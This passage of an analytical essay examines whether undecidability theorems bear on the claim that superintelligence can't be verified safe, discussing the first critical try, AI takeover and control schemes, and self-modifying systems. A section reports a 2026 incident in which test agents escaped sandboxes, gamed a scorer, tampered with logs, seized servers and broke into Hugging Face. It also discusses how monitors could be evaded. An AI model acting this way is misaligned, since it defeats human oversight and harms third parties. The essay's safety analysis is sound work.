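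As far as anyone knows, nobody had proved the complete software of any of these craft free of faults, and some of them worked anyway. How closely the rehearsal resembled the mission mattered more than proof. This helps critics of the stakes reply only a little. If the loss would be a thousand times the gain, the acceptable risk is about 0.1%, and every space agency fails more often than once in a thousand missions. Space agencies also get more tries than "one-shot" suggests. After NASA lost Mars Observer, it sent other probes to Mars.

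*Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?* contains a more general version of the worry, that software almost never works on its first test. That is true, but programmers have usually run a program thousands of times before their company releases it. The trouble with Ariane 5 was that its software's past runs had been on a different rocket.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky had already made the argument in June 2022, in a list of reasons he expected AI to kill everyone. He wrote that people can learn all sorts of things from weaker systems whose failures they survive, but at some point they will run a system that could kill them, and from then on they can't learn from a bad enough mistake. Alignment (roughly, getting a system to want what people want it to) therefore has to work on the "first critical try".

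He thought ordinary science could manage this with a hundred years and unlimited retries. No number of retries would make the halting problem decidable, so the difficulty he had in mind was a shortage of attempts, not the limit Turing proved.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeated the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe a gap between the time before an AI can kill everyone, when all the testing takes place, and the time after, when the results have to hold. In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky complains that people keep misunderstanding "one shot" to mean that nobody can learn anything beforehand, and suggests calling it the Irretrievability Problem instead.

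A reader replied with a collection of criticisms of the earlier version. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had accused Yudkowsky of conflating "you have to get it right the first time" with "you can't learn from earlier failures". Christiano expected people to learn a lot from trial and error. Sam Marks, another researcher, thought AI systems might start trying to deceive people before they were good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. Carlsmith had pointed out that people can still learn from failures that don't kill everyone, for example by catching an AI that tries to take over and fails.

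Yudkowsky answers that people will learn something but may not learn enough. Any test that people can be sure of surviving uses an AI that can't kill them, and an AI that reasons correctly will know that it can't. He compares this to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. They may return the ten dollars only because it isn't worth stealing.

People do hand over large sums, though, relying partly on the person's record and partly on auditors, second signatures and courts. Yudkowsky's point is strongest against relying on the record. Whether similar safeguards can exist for AI depends on whether people can keep enough power to use them.

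One of Yudkowsky's readers said that the real disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weak systems would carry over to strong ones, and that nothing in the essay settles this. Suppose the first critical try always succeeds if the lessons carry over and fails half the time if they don't. Someone who is 90% sure that they carry over should then expect a 5% chance of failure, and would have to be more than 99.8% sure to get it below 0.1%. So you can think that practice on weaker systems will probably work and still have a strong reason not to build a superintelligence yet. But 5% is also far below the near certainty of failure that Yampolskiy claims.

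Another reply is that developers can deploy AI gradually. Yampolskiy told Fridman that present systems do limited damage when they fail because their abilities are limited, and that the damage will grow with their abilities. If he is right and abilities grow in small steps, failures should also get worse in small steps, and people should see some serious accidents before a fatal one. The exception is a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to win. To observers, a series of such systems would look like steady progress in safety.

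Gradual change also helps only if people can keep up with it. Yudkowsky gives the example of Germany's invasion of France in 1940. The German army crossed the border one unit after another, but France couldn't rebuild its defences between one unit and the next. One of his readers restated the problem as a race between how fast a system goes off course and how fast somebody can correct it. Releasing software to one customer in a hundred works because the harm grows with the number of customers, but a system that can copy itself may spread beyond those first customers.

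People may also be able to avoid a critical try altogether. For Carlsmith, a try is critical when an AI has a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it would succeed if it tried to kill or disempower everyone. He thinks people should aim never to let a single system gain that advantage, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop it. This would probably require other powerful AIs, which might then take over by working together. He suggests limiting the ways they could coordinate, but expects this to be difficult with highly superintelligent systems. Even without coordinating, many systems might grab power at about the same time, for example during a war. Carlsmith thinks failures that are months apart would be easier to guard against, because people could recover from one before the next.

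Yudkowsky objects that this only moves the problem. If people set several AIs to restrain one another and the arrangement fails badly enough, everyone dies and nobody can improve it. He also expects superintelligences to make deals with one another that exclude people.

He is right that no such plan guarantees a second chance, but a plan can still make a fatal failure less likely. Having no second chance makes an error more harmful without making one more likely on a given try. Carlsmith points out that you take a kind of critical try whenever you drink from a new bottle of water, since you couldn't learn from the mistake if it contained deadly poison. Nobody worries, because it almost certainly doesn't. And as one of Yudkowsky's readers noted, both sides in a war for survival get only one try, and one of them usually wins.

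### Finding out by running it

Nothing so far has involved computability. The best connection is that unsafe behaviour, like halting, is semi-decidable, so watching a program can prove it dangerous but never safe. Pérez-Acle compares this to a smoke alarm, which gives definite information only when it goes off.

The bank in the first example relies on being able to correct failures. It releases the software, watches, and patches whatever goes wrong, so it never needs to confirm beforehand that nothing will. Finding a fault this way leads to a few complaints and some refunds when the harm is repairable, but when it is irreparable, the catastrophe has already happened by the time anyone finds the fault. People would need to know in advance whether anything will go wrong, and in general no algorithm can determine that.

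This premise explains how someone could accept that no software can be verified and still treat superintelligence differently. The theorems also apply to the bank's software, but they don't matter much there because the bank can wait for a failure and then correct it. They start to matter when a failure can't be corrected.

The Castle Bravo nuclear test is a small example. Its designers had left out a reaction, and the explosion that revealed their mistake also caused the harm. Michael Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that the unexpected fallout killed people, though the exact number is disputed, and seriously exposed more than a thousand others to radiation.

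However, the designers could have discovered the missing reaction through a smaller experiment instead of a full-scale bomb. Similarly, in Pérez-Acle's model, one program can run a copy of another without letting the copy's actions reach the outside world. A gatekeeper can copy a suspect program and change the instruction to open the safe so that it only writes a line in a log. If the original would open the safe at step 500, the copy writes the line at step 500, and the safe stays shut. You can do the same with HaltHarm by replacing HarmHumans with a harmless routine. Semi-decidability means that a finite run will reveal the violation, but that can be a run of the harmless copy.

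In practice the copy may not behave like the original. Pérez-Acle's safety rule is about one run on one fixed input, so a copy can repeat that run exactly. The input to a superintelligence would be years of events in the real world, which nobody can reproduce. A program that opens the safe only when a genuine customer writes to it will seem harmless in any simulation without genuine customers. A sufficiently capable system might also work out that it was in a simulation, or break out of it. These are good reasons to distrust simulations, but none of them comes from Turing's or Rice's theorem, and they would be just as serious if every question about the program were decidable.

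A time limit shows the same thing. Whether a program breaks a rule within a fixed number of steps is always decidable, because a checker can run it for that long. Suppose people let a system run for one day at a time and check each day in advance by running a copy on a computer ten times as fast. The check would take 2.4 hours and would catch every violation in advance if people knew the next day's input, but they don't. Neither faster computers nor an algorithm that solved the halting problem would tell them what it will be.

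The difference between confirming harm and confirming safety also appears where no theorem applies. A program that adds two 64-digit binary numbers always halts and has a finite number of possible inputs, so its correctness is decidable. A single wrong sum proves that it has a fault, but a billion right sums leave nearly all of the $2^{128}$ possible inputs untested. Trying them all at a billion sums a second would take about $10^{22}$ years. A tester therefore faces the same imbalance as someone who watches for the safe to open. It arises whenever there are far more cases than anyone has time to try.

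Agarwal, whose work Großmann cites, shows that people can't in general certify from a finite number of observations that a system is aligned if its possible inputs are unlimited. Großmann concludes that safety needs continuous adaptation rather than a single verification. That approach would be sensible for a bank, but it assumes that people survive each failure and can still adapt afterwards, which contradicts the third premise.

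The connection is weaker still for harms that have no definite moment. Opening a safe happens at a particular step, but people might lose control of their institutions to AI so slowly that no single event showed it. Even a real run would then not clearly confirm the loss in time. A patient observer can catch every violation only if the rule is precise enough that the observer can recognize one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

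The OpenAI agents that escaped from their test environment in July 2026 then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. To measure the model's full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards and relied on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers.

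OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for the answers elsewhere. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorized message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on every task, then they spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. OpenAI says its scorer didn't include the check they were trying to get around, so the attack gained them nothing.

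OpenAI's technical report (2026) contains the dates when people noticed the problem and acted. Artifactory, the server that appears in most of the events, supplied software packages to the sandboxes.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used Artifactory as a message board and reached the internet through it | An OpenAI team noticed both |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of Artifactory | An alert went off, and on-call staff let the run continue |
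| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it stopped working | OpenAI closed the holes it had found and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Got back online and rebuilt the message board in folder names | |
| 11–16 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI computing cluster | After another alert, OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to the intrusion |
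| 23–25 July | | OpenAI locked away the model's weights, then stopped all training and use of it |

This story is encouraging for someone who thinks people can learn from small failures. Nobody died, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. The agents did not hide what they were doing very well. Many of them wrote in their working notes that the attack was probably outside the scope of the task, and some refused to take part. OpenAI says its automated monitors, which check such notes but weren't running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. When OpenAI later gave the model the same instructions and controls as customers' versions, its tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

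OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. Staff are now supposed to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. The company called the incident a "warning shot", which is what Marks and Christiano would have hoped for.

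The dates are less encouraging, because about eight weeks passed between an OpenAI team first noticing the agents' internet access and the company stopping the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several signs that the company missed or didn't act on. OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July held for about two days. Hugging Face knew that AI agents were responsible when it announced the intrusion, but according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it didn't know which model was behind them. The two companies made the connection only after OpenAI found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

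Going back to an earlier version didn't undo all the damage either. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a signing key and forging code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator control. On 29 July, OpenAI found another saved copy from the same family of models still in use. This is the Viking problem again, because the agents controlled parts of the infrastructure that the company needed to contain them. The company recovered because it still controlled the rest and the agents were pursuing a better score rather than lasting control.

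The estimate that the monitors would have caught the attack also deserves some caution. OpenAI says it used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the test was on a case it already knew about. The monitors also depend on notes in which the agents describe their plans fairly openly. A system that hid its plans would be harder to catch, and according to Greenblatt some of these agents did try to tamper with logs. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

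Outsiders have been able to check only part of what happened. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That leaves out the warnings in May and June and the containment after 19 July, so the evidence for how people noticed and stopped the agents comes mainly from OpenAI's own account, parts of which the security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate.

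METR has since called for independent investigators to trace such misbehaviour to its causes, including particular training runs, and to assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI published its own findings 106 days after an agent posted the first message on the board. If a company trains a more capable model every few months, it may start the next one before it knows what went wrong with the last, unless it pauses as OpenAI did.

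## Whether the undecidability results do any work

We can explain how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without computability theory, but the theorems of Turing and Rice might still matter to the stakes reply in general. In the numbered argument they could support only step 1, that nobody can verify any software with certainty. We can test whether they matter by removing them from step 1, or by supposing that somebody has got round them, and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

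### Step 1 without the theorems

Step 1 is easy to support without the theorems. Large programs contain bugs, testers can't run a program long enough to show that it almost never fails, and whoever checks a proof may make a mistake. If these facts replace the theorems and steps 2 to 4 stay the same, the conclusion follows just as well.

It even follows slightly better, because step 1 covers all software, including programs as simple as the even-numbered counter, and only the fallibility of checkers casts any doubt on those.

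A defender might answer that the theorems make step 1 permanent, since nobody will ever write the program that Turing ruled out, however much tools and tests improve. This is true, but it helps only if that permanent limit is what keeps people from getting the risk low enough. Suppose the acceptable risk is 0.1%. If the best available checks leave a 1% chance that a particular system is unsafe, people shouldn't run it. If better checks cut that chance to 0.01%, they can, even though Rice's theorem still holds.

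*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) states a limit through error rates instead of undecidability. A system keeps proposing changes to itself, and a gate accepts or rejects each one. For the $n$th change, let $\delta_n$ be the chance that the gate accepts it if it is unsafe, and $t_n$ the chance that the gate accepts it if it is safe. The paper requires that

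$$\sum \delta_n < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum t_n = \infty.$$

The condition on $\delta_n$ keeps the total risk bounded, so the system has some chance of never accepting an unsafe change. The condition on $t_n$ means the system never stops improving.

Meeting both conditions is hard. If a gate is at most a thousand times as likely to accept a safe change as an unsafe one, the sum of the $t_n$ is at most a thousand times the sum of the $\delta_n$, so bounded risk implies bounded improvement. To meet both, a gate has to keep getting better at telling safe changes from unsafe ones. For example, if it accepted unsafe changes with probability $\delta_n = 0.001/n^2$ and safe ones with probability $t_n = 1/n$, the total risk would stay below 0.17% while the expected number of improvements grew without limit.

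Nobody needs infinitely many improvements, though. A developer who plans a thousand changes and wants a total risk of at most 0.1% needs a gate that accepts an unsafe change no more than one time in a million. That target is demanding, but engineers can in principle measure how close they are to it, and it would be just as demanding if every question about programs were decidable.

### If somebody could answer every halting question

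Suppose you had an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that always answers correctly whether a program will stop. To find out whether a program ever opens the safe, you would write a second program that runs a copy of the first and stops only when the copy tries to open the safe. Then you would ask the oracle whether the second program stops. One question would settle whether the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture ever opens the safe.

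Pérez-Acle proves that a halting oracle would not be enough to decide whether every customer eventually gets an answer, or whether a program publishes the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. You could ask the oracle about any one customer, but there are infinitely many. Deciding either question requires a stronger oracle, which answers halting questions about machines that can consult the ordinary one. Turing's argument also shows that no machine with an oracle can decide halting for all machines with the same oracle, so people would have to keep the oracle away from the systems they were checking.

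Even if they managed that and had the stronger oracle, they would still need to specify a question for it. Opening the safe is a single instruction that a computer can recognize, and Pérez-Acle says explicitly that it is a specified event, not a model of harm. Harm usually happens outside the program. To determine whether an AI's email will start a bank run, the oracle needs a program that models the people who read the email and the people they talk to, which nobody has and the oracle doesn't provide.

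Großmann gives an example in which the missing fact doesn't exist yet. An AI helps a drug company improve how one protein binds to another, which seems harmless. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related kind of binding, and the same help becomes dangerous. Even a perfect reading of the AI's code wouldn't have revealed this.

The oracle wouldn't settle disagreements about values either. Großmann points out that people's values conflict and change over time, and that AI systems may change the values by which people later judge them. Suppose a hospital replaces its night nurses with machines, and the patients live slightly longer but feel lonelier. Even if the oracle predicted both effects perfectly, people could still disagree about whether to count the change as harm. Some philosophers propose aligning AI with principles chosen through a fair process instead of with one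 set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible, but says that people would have to agree on what makes a process fair.

Disagreement about values matters less for the disasters the stakes reply is about, since almost everyone agrees that killing everybody would be harmful. The difficulty is translating "kills everybody" into something a checker can look for in a system's outputs. Those outputs may be orders to a laboratory or advice to a minister, and whether they kill anyone depends on what happens afterwards.

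Yampolskiy more or less says this himself. He told Fridman that people don't know how to prove things about the physical world or about anyone's mental states. If he is right, people couldn't verify a superintelligence even with an oracle for undecidable problems, so his conclusion doesn't depend on the theorems.

An oracle would still be very useful. Many safety conditions are precise, such as "no program in this sandbox ever writes to a file outside it", and an oracle could settle those, even for sandboxes too complicated to prove safe today. That would have helped OpenAI a lot in July. A company with an oracle could make it much harder to let an AI loose by accident, but it still couldn't tell whether the AI's permitted messages to staff would lead them to do something terrible.

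### Finite computers

The original questions are decidable for a real computer, because a machine with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ states. If it runs for more than $2^m$ steps without any new input, it must have revisited a state, and from then on it repeats itself. So if the safe is still shut after $2^m$ steps, it will stay shut. This is easy to check for very small machines. Pérez-Acle sorted all 2,744 possible machines with three states and found that 1,850 were safe.

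The method quickly becomes impractical as memory grows. A machine with 20 bits of memory has about a million states. With 80 bits, it has about $10^{24}$, and a computer that went through $10^{18}$ states a second would need two weeks. With 300 bits, it has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and an ordinary laptop has more than a hundred billion bits of memory.

Pérez-Acle's time-budget theorem shows that no checker can always work out the answer by reading the program instead of going through the states. Suppose a program may run for at most T steps, and the question is whether it opens the safe in that time. Running it for T steps answers the question. By the theorem, any checker that is right about every program, for every T, must take roughly T steps on some of them.

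The proof uses a relative of Contrary, the program that asks a checker about itself and does the opposite. For each budget T, Pérez-Acle constructs a program $d_T$ that runs the checker on $d_T$'s own code and on the number T. If the verdict is "permitted", $d_T$ opens the safe, and if it is "forbidden", $d_T$ does nothing. If the verdict arrived with time to spare, it would be wrong either way. The checker is always right, so the verdict must arrive too late for $d_T$ to act on it. Running one program inside another takes some extra time, so for large budgets the checker's own running time $t$ has to satisfy

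$$t \ge \frac{T}{c},$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the checker and on how efficiently one program can run another. If $c$ is 100 and programs may run for a year, the checker needs at least three and a half days for the worst one.

The program $d_T$ is short because T is the only part that gets longer. Doubling T adds one binary digit to the program but doubles the time the checker needs. For machines with $m$ bits of memory, a budget of $2^m$ covers everything, so each extra bit of memory doubles the work in the worst case. Pérez-Acle concludes that a code check that is always right can't be much faster than running the program in a sandbox for the full time.

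Complexity results largely replace undecidability results once we treat computers as finite. The proof has the same structure, but "no algorithm can" becomes "no algorithm can in any reasonable time". Complexity results also have the same weaknesses for the defender's purposes. They are worst-case, they apply to web browsers as much as to AI, and they don't rule out a checker that may answer "unknown".

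Großmann collects several complexity results about systems much closer to real AI. Verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method avoids enormous running times in the worst case. For a simplified kind of transformer, the design behind today's language models, verification is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed in the worst case provably grows exponentially. These results help a defender more than Turing's theorem does, because they don't depend on unlimited memory or on networks that run arbitrary programs. But Großmann says that they too are worst-case results, which make a general procedure unlikely without implying that every restricted system is hard to verify.

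Undecidability also returns if someone wants a guarantee for finite computers of every size. Gumbau Mezquita bases this point on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For example, on a machine with $m$ bits of memory, the Goldbach program can test even numbers only up to some limit before it runs out of room. So for any given $m$, we can find out whether the safe stays shut. But finding out whether it stays shut for every $m$ would mean settling Goldbach's conjecture.

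A defender might want such a guarantee for a system that could keep acquiring hardware, but there is a limit to how much hardware anyone could build on Earth, and a guarantee up to that limit would be enough. There are far too many states to check them all, but that is a problem of complexity, not undecidability.

### The same program at different stakes

A chess club uses a spreadsheet program to track its members' fees, and a hospital uses the same program to calculate drug doses. Every question about the program that is undecidable for the hospital is also undecidable for the chess club. Yet the hospital should check its spreadsheets much more carefully, because its mistakes can do more harm. The theorems can't explain this difference, because they hold equally in both cases.

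Defenders can coherently reply that a shared factor may still be necessary. Oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned down and the house next door didn't, because it surrounds both, but neither could have burned without it. In the same way, undecidability might affect all software but do harm only when the stakes are high enough.

If we remove undecidability by supposing an oracle or a finite computer, verifying a superintelligence remains almost as difficult. The difficulty would go away if people could be sure enough, in some other way, that a particular system was safe. So the shared factor that the stakes reply needs is uncertainty about the system in question, and there would be plenty of that even without undecidability.

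Undecidability might be enough to block verification by itself, even though other obstacles would block it too. If so, the fact that verification would still fail without undecidability doesn't show that undecidability is irrelevant. To test this, suppose all the other obstacles disappeared. Nobody makes mistakes in proofs, and everyone agrees on a precise definition of harm that covers the physical world. Developers could then design a system together with a proof of its safety, and no theorem forbids that for a particular system. But they would have no method that was sure to give an answer for an arbitrary system that hadn't been designed for proof. In that world, undecidability would matter only to people who had to judge systems they hadn't chosen.

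The theorems don't support Yampolskiy's own division of AI systems either. Yampolskiy's survey of control problems distinguishes deterministic systems, which always do the same thing with the same input, from systems that don't, and describes the deterministic ones as much easier to control. This may well be right in practice, but Turing and Rice proved their theorems about deterministic machines.

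### One checker for every future system

The theorems are strongest against somebody who promises a universal checker. Suppose a company offers to examine any AI system, now or in the future, and always return a correct verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". We know without testing the product that it must sometimes be wrong or fail to answer, however much money and intelligence go into it. The essay *Alignment is Hard: An Uncomputable Alignment Problem* grants that its undecidability result is worst-case, but presents it as a useful answer to developers' claims that they can detect alignment.

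A more patient company might offer a table giving the right verdict on every program up to a certain length, with a longer table each year. Pérez-Acle points out that a correct table exists for each length, since it is a finite list of answers. But no algorithm can produce all the tables, because anyone who had it could look up the verdict on any program, which the undecidability results rule out. The company might get the early tables right and then get stuck, and it would have no general way of telling when.

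Few people make such promises explicitly, but some plans come close. A developer might hope to train one very good automated checker and let it approve every later model without further human thought. A regulator might want a single test that every system has to pass. The theorems show that such a checker needs a third answer, "unknown", and that somebody has to decide in advance what happens to systems that receive it. They don't show how often the checker will give that answer.

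### Safety that has to survive a change

Systems that rewrite themselves seem to need a universal checker more than any others, because nobody knows in advance which programs they will become. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies checks on the relation between an agent and a change it proposes to make to itself. Its difficult cases, like Contrary, rely on programs that refer to their own code.

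In the latest version of his paper, Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a fixed update rule that takes any program's code and returns the code of its next version. A program keeps its status if it is safe both before and after the update, or unsafe both times. He assumes that the rule treats programs with the same behaviour alike, so whether a program keeps its status depends only on what it does. He also assumes that at least one program keeps its status and at least one safe program becomes unsafe. He then applies Rice's theorem one level up, to the property of keeping one's status. The assumptions make this property non-trivial in the theorem's sense, so no algorithm can decide it for every program.

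His conclusion about systems that people already know to be safe doesn't quite follow, and his own example shows why. He counts a program as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and his update rule keeps only the program's answer for the input zero, so every updated program fails to answer most inputs. You can't decide in general whether the present version is safe, but if you know that it is, you also know that the next one won't be.

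For some other update rules, no algorithm can always tell whether a safe system's next version will be safe. Suppose each present version prints the description of a puzzle and stops, so it is known to be safe. The update rule turns it into a program that searches for a solution to that puzzle and does something unsafe if it finds one. The next version is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and no algorithm can decide that for every puzzle. This is the halting argument of Alfonseca and colleagues with an update step added.

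His claim that lasting certification has to wait until a system's behaviour stops changing is also too strong. Consider a program that starts at zero, repeatedly adds two, and prints the running total. Its next version adds four each time, the one after that adds six, and so on without end. Every version opens the safe if its total ever reaches seven. No two versions behave alike, but their totals are always even, so one short proof shows that none of them will open the safe. Some update rules can therefore preserve a particular kind of safety. He allows for this when he says that restricting a system to a small, fixed set of permitted changes may take it outside his theorem, though the system would lose some ability to improve.

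*The Self-Improvement Problem* describes Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, which can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after finding a proof that the rewrite increases expected utility, a measure of its predicted performance. A similar machine could require a proof of safety. It would reject many safe changes because it couldn't find the proofs, but undecidability wouldn't force it to accept an unsafe one. People would still have to define safety.

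Some of Gumbau Mezquita's most practical points don't need undecidability. He imagines a series of versions, each of which passes every test devised so far and fails the next one. Building such a series takes only a table of the right answers to the existing tests, and the argument relies only on the fact that every set of tests is finite. He also observes that if a system keeps working while somebody checks its new version, it acts unchecked until the check is finished. The remedy is to make it wait, which may be expensive for a company whose competitors don't wait.

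He acknowledges that the question is empirical, and that no general theorem can settle in advance whether a particular deployed system ever falls into one of the gaps. This is a large concession for anyone who wants to use his results to show that superintelligence will be unsafe.

### Supervisors for the supervisors

If no simple program can check a general AI, another AI might check it, and a third might check the second. Gumbau Mezquita rejects this plan with his version of the verifier regress, in which each new supervisor needs checking too. He argues that a supervisor weaker than the system it watches has a blind spot that the system can exploit, and that one at least as capable is as hard to certify as the system itself.

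He argues that a weak supervisor has a blind spot by letting it observe a fixed list of inputs. The system then updates itself to misbehave on one input outside the list. The supervisor sees exactly what it saw before and gives the same verdict. This is a fair account of a supervisor that only watches behaviour. But a supervisor can also read the code, and a short proof about the code can cover infinitely many inputs.

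His argument about capable supervisors assumes that they modify themselves too. A supervisor may need to represent anything the supervised system could do, but that doesn't mean it has to rewrite its own code while it works. If the developers leave it unchanged, the result about surviving an update doesn't apply. Rice's theorem still means that no general method can certify every such supervisor, but the developers only have to certify theirs. That may be extremely difficult, since a capable supervisor would probably be a large neural network itself, but the difficulty then comes from its size and the lack of a precise definition of good supervision.

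Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, draw a more surprising conclusion from similar premises. They prove from the halting problem and Gödel's theorem that people can't fully control AI agents, and they describe misalignment as inevitable. They also say that a central system in charge of the agents would be one more uncontrollable agent. Instead they recommend a mixture of competing AIs with different aims, so that the AIs closest to human interests can stop any single AI from dominating.

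The halting problem can't show that misalignment is "inevitable". Even if no method can predict every agent, it doesn't follow that any particular agent is misaligned. Undecidability also doesn't support the recommendation to prefer competing agents to a central controller. A group of programs running together is itself one larger program, so if undecidability is a reason to distrust the controller, it is an equally good reason to distrust the group.

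They tested the idea by having language models debate ten ethical questions and analysing 1,029 comments. A human expert made provocative arguments in the debates between commercial models, and two of the models did so in the debates between openly available ones. The open models changed their opinions much more often and ranged over more than twelve clusters of ideas, while the commercial models stayed close to their original positions.

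The two groups faced different provocateurs, which may partly explain the difference between them. More importantly, none of the models had any power over the others, so the debates couldn't show whether variety prevents one system from dominating. The case for keeping several systems in balance is about power, and it would be much the same if every program were predictable in principle.

### Systems that always stop

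Some researchers respond to the theorems by proposing that people build different systems. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an early version of their paper on machines that halt, start with an ordinary neural network, which always stops because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. If its inputs are L bits long, there are $2^L$ of them, and in principle somebody could check the output for each one, so whether the network is aligned is decidable. They agree that nobody could do this in practice, since a message of 100 characters takes about 800 bits, which already gives more than $10^{240}$ possible inputs.

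Instead, they suggest checking each output as the network produces it. A program they call a judge takes the input and output and returns "true" or "false". If it returns "false", the system replaces the output with a harmless standard answer that the judge approves. The system as a whole then always satisfies the judge, whatever the network does. For instance, if a network that detects cats in pictures reports a confidence of 130%, a simple rule can replace the number with 100%. This avoids the theorems because nobody has to predict what the network will do. They say the main difficulty is defining the judge, which is also the difficulty that remained after we supposed an oracle.

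The guarantee weakens when the network runs in a loop, as it does in a language model agent. The network stops after each step, but the agent may run forever. The judge also checks only one output at a time. If a bank's judge blocks payments above $1,000, an agent could still empty an account with a hundred payments of $900.

Melo and colleagues therefore want the whole agent to be guaranteed to halt. One way is a counter that forces it into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They suggest aiming for something like $2^{80}$ steps instead of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, and for few enough final states, perhaps 32, that experts can examine each one. They add that halting makes it possible in principle to find out whether a system is aligned, but doesn't make it aligned.

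Even that is true only if the possible inputs are limited. Pérez-Acle gives a program that always stops but still leads to an undecidable question. On input $n$, it runs some puzzle-solving program for $n$ steps, then returns 1 if the puzzle has been solved and 0 if not. Deciding whether it returns 0 for all inputs means deciding whether the puzzle has no solution. So the argument of Melo and colleagues depends on a neural network's fixed input length as much as on its halting.

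Gumbau Mezquita objects that the approach of Melo and colleagues only moves the difficulty. Checking one finite machine is decidable but may be too slow to be practical, and a check that covers all finite machines is undecidable. He is right about a general test for every system that always stops. But Melo and colleagues mainly want developers to build from parts already proved safe, which doesn't require a general test.

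By Gumbau Mezquita's definition, a system built this way couldn't be a superintelligence, because he thinks a general AI must be able to run any program and modify itself without restriction. But a system doesn't need those abilities to outperform people in every domain. People design bridges, write novels and discover medicines, and nobody thinks they do it by carrying out arbitrary computations for an unlimited time. A limit of ten years on each task would hardly affect what a system could do. People already accept such limits on general-purpose programs. The Ethereum network, which runs programs that strangers submit, limits the computation in every transaction.

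Developers connect language models to general-purpose computers, as in the agents Franco and Gershenson describe, because the models can do much more that way. This connection introduces undecidable cases, although a time limit can remove them.

A limit on the agent may also fail to cover everything it starts. In July, some of OpenAI's agents regained control of a server by using a key and code that earlier agents had left there. If an agent stops on schedule but leaves a program running on somebody else's computer, the guarantee that the agent halts doesn't establish when that program will stop.

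## What the reply would justify: proof before release, a risk limit or a ban

A government that accepted every premise of the stakes reply would still have to choose a policy. It could stop companies from releasing a powerful system until they had shown that it was safe, set an acceptable level of risk and allow any system that stayed below it, or ban superintelligence permanently. Defenders of the reply move fairly freely between these policies, but the policies require different premises.

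### Who has to show what

Hunt and Yampolskiy appeal to the precautionary principle, which they describe as a long-standing approach that "urges positive proof of safety before real-world deployment". They want companies to have to show that their AI products are safe, instead of the public having to show that they aren't. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy said that car makers and drug companies already have to carry out safety studies, get government approval and remain responsible for what happens. He complained that AI companies can deploy whatever they want, while he has to explain how their system is going to kill everyone.

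The size of the possible loss is enough to justify requiring proof of safety before release. If the public has to prove that a drug is dangerous, a company can sell one that nobody has tested. Making the company prove safety first prevents this, and it is the better rule whenever selling a bad drug does much more harm than delaying a good one. The risk of a few hundred deaths is enough to justify the rule for a drug, even though the drug has no plans of its own and the company can take it off the market.

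But the comparison with drugs doesn't support a demand for certainty. If a trial gives a drug to 3,000 people and none of them has a particular side effect, the drug could still cause it in one patient in 1,000, because a trial of that size would miss it about 5% of the time. Regulators approve drugs on evidence like this. Yampolskiy first asks AI companies for "appropriate safety studies", but a few sentences later he wants them to explain why their system definitely can't go wrong, which no drug company could do for a drug.

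Proof before release may also come too late. An untested drug does no harm in storage, but an unreleased model might. Yampolskiy imagines a company that trains a model for nine months without knowing that it became superintelligent after two, and by the time anyone tests it, it is already dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before release. So a defender who expects a system to search for gaps, and expects no second chance, needs the evidence before training continues.

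### Safety cases and pacing in late 2026

OpenAI now accepts something close to this. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used them. The layered argument that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider wouldn't destroy the Earth resembled a safety case.

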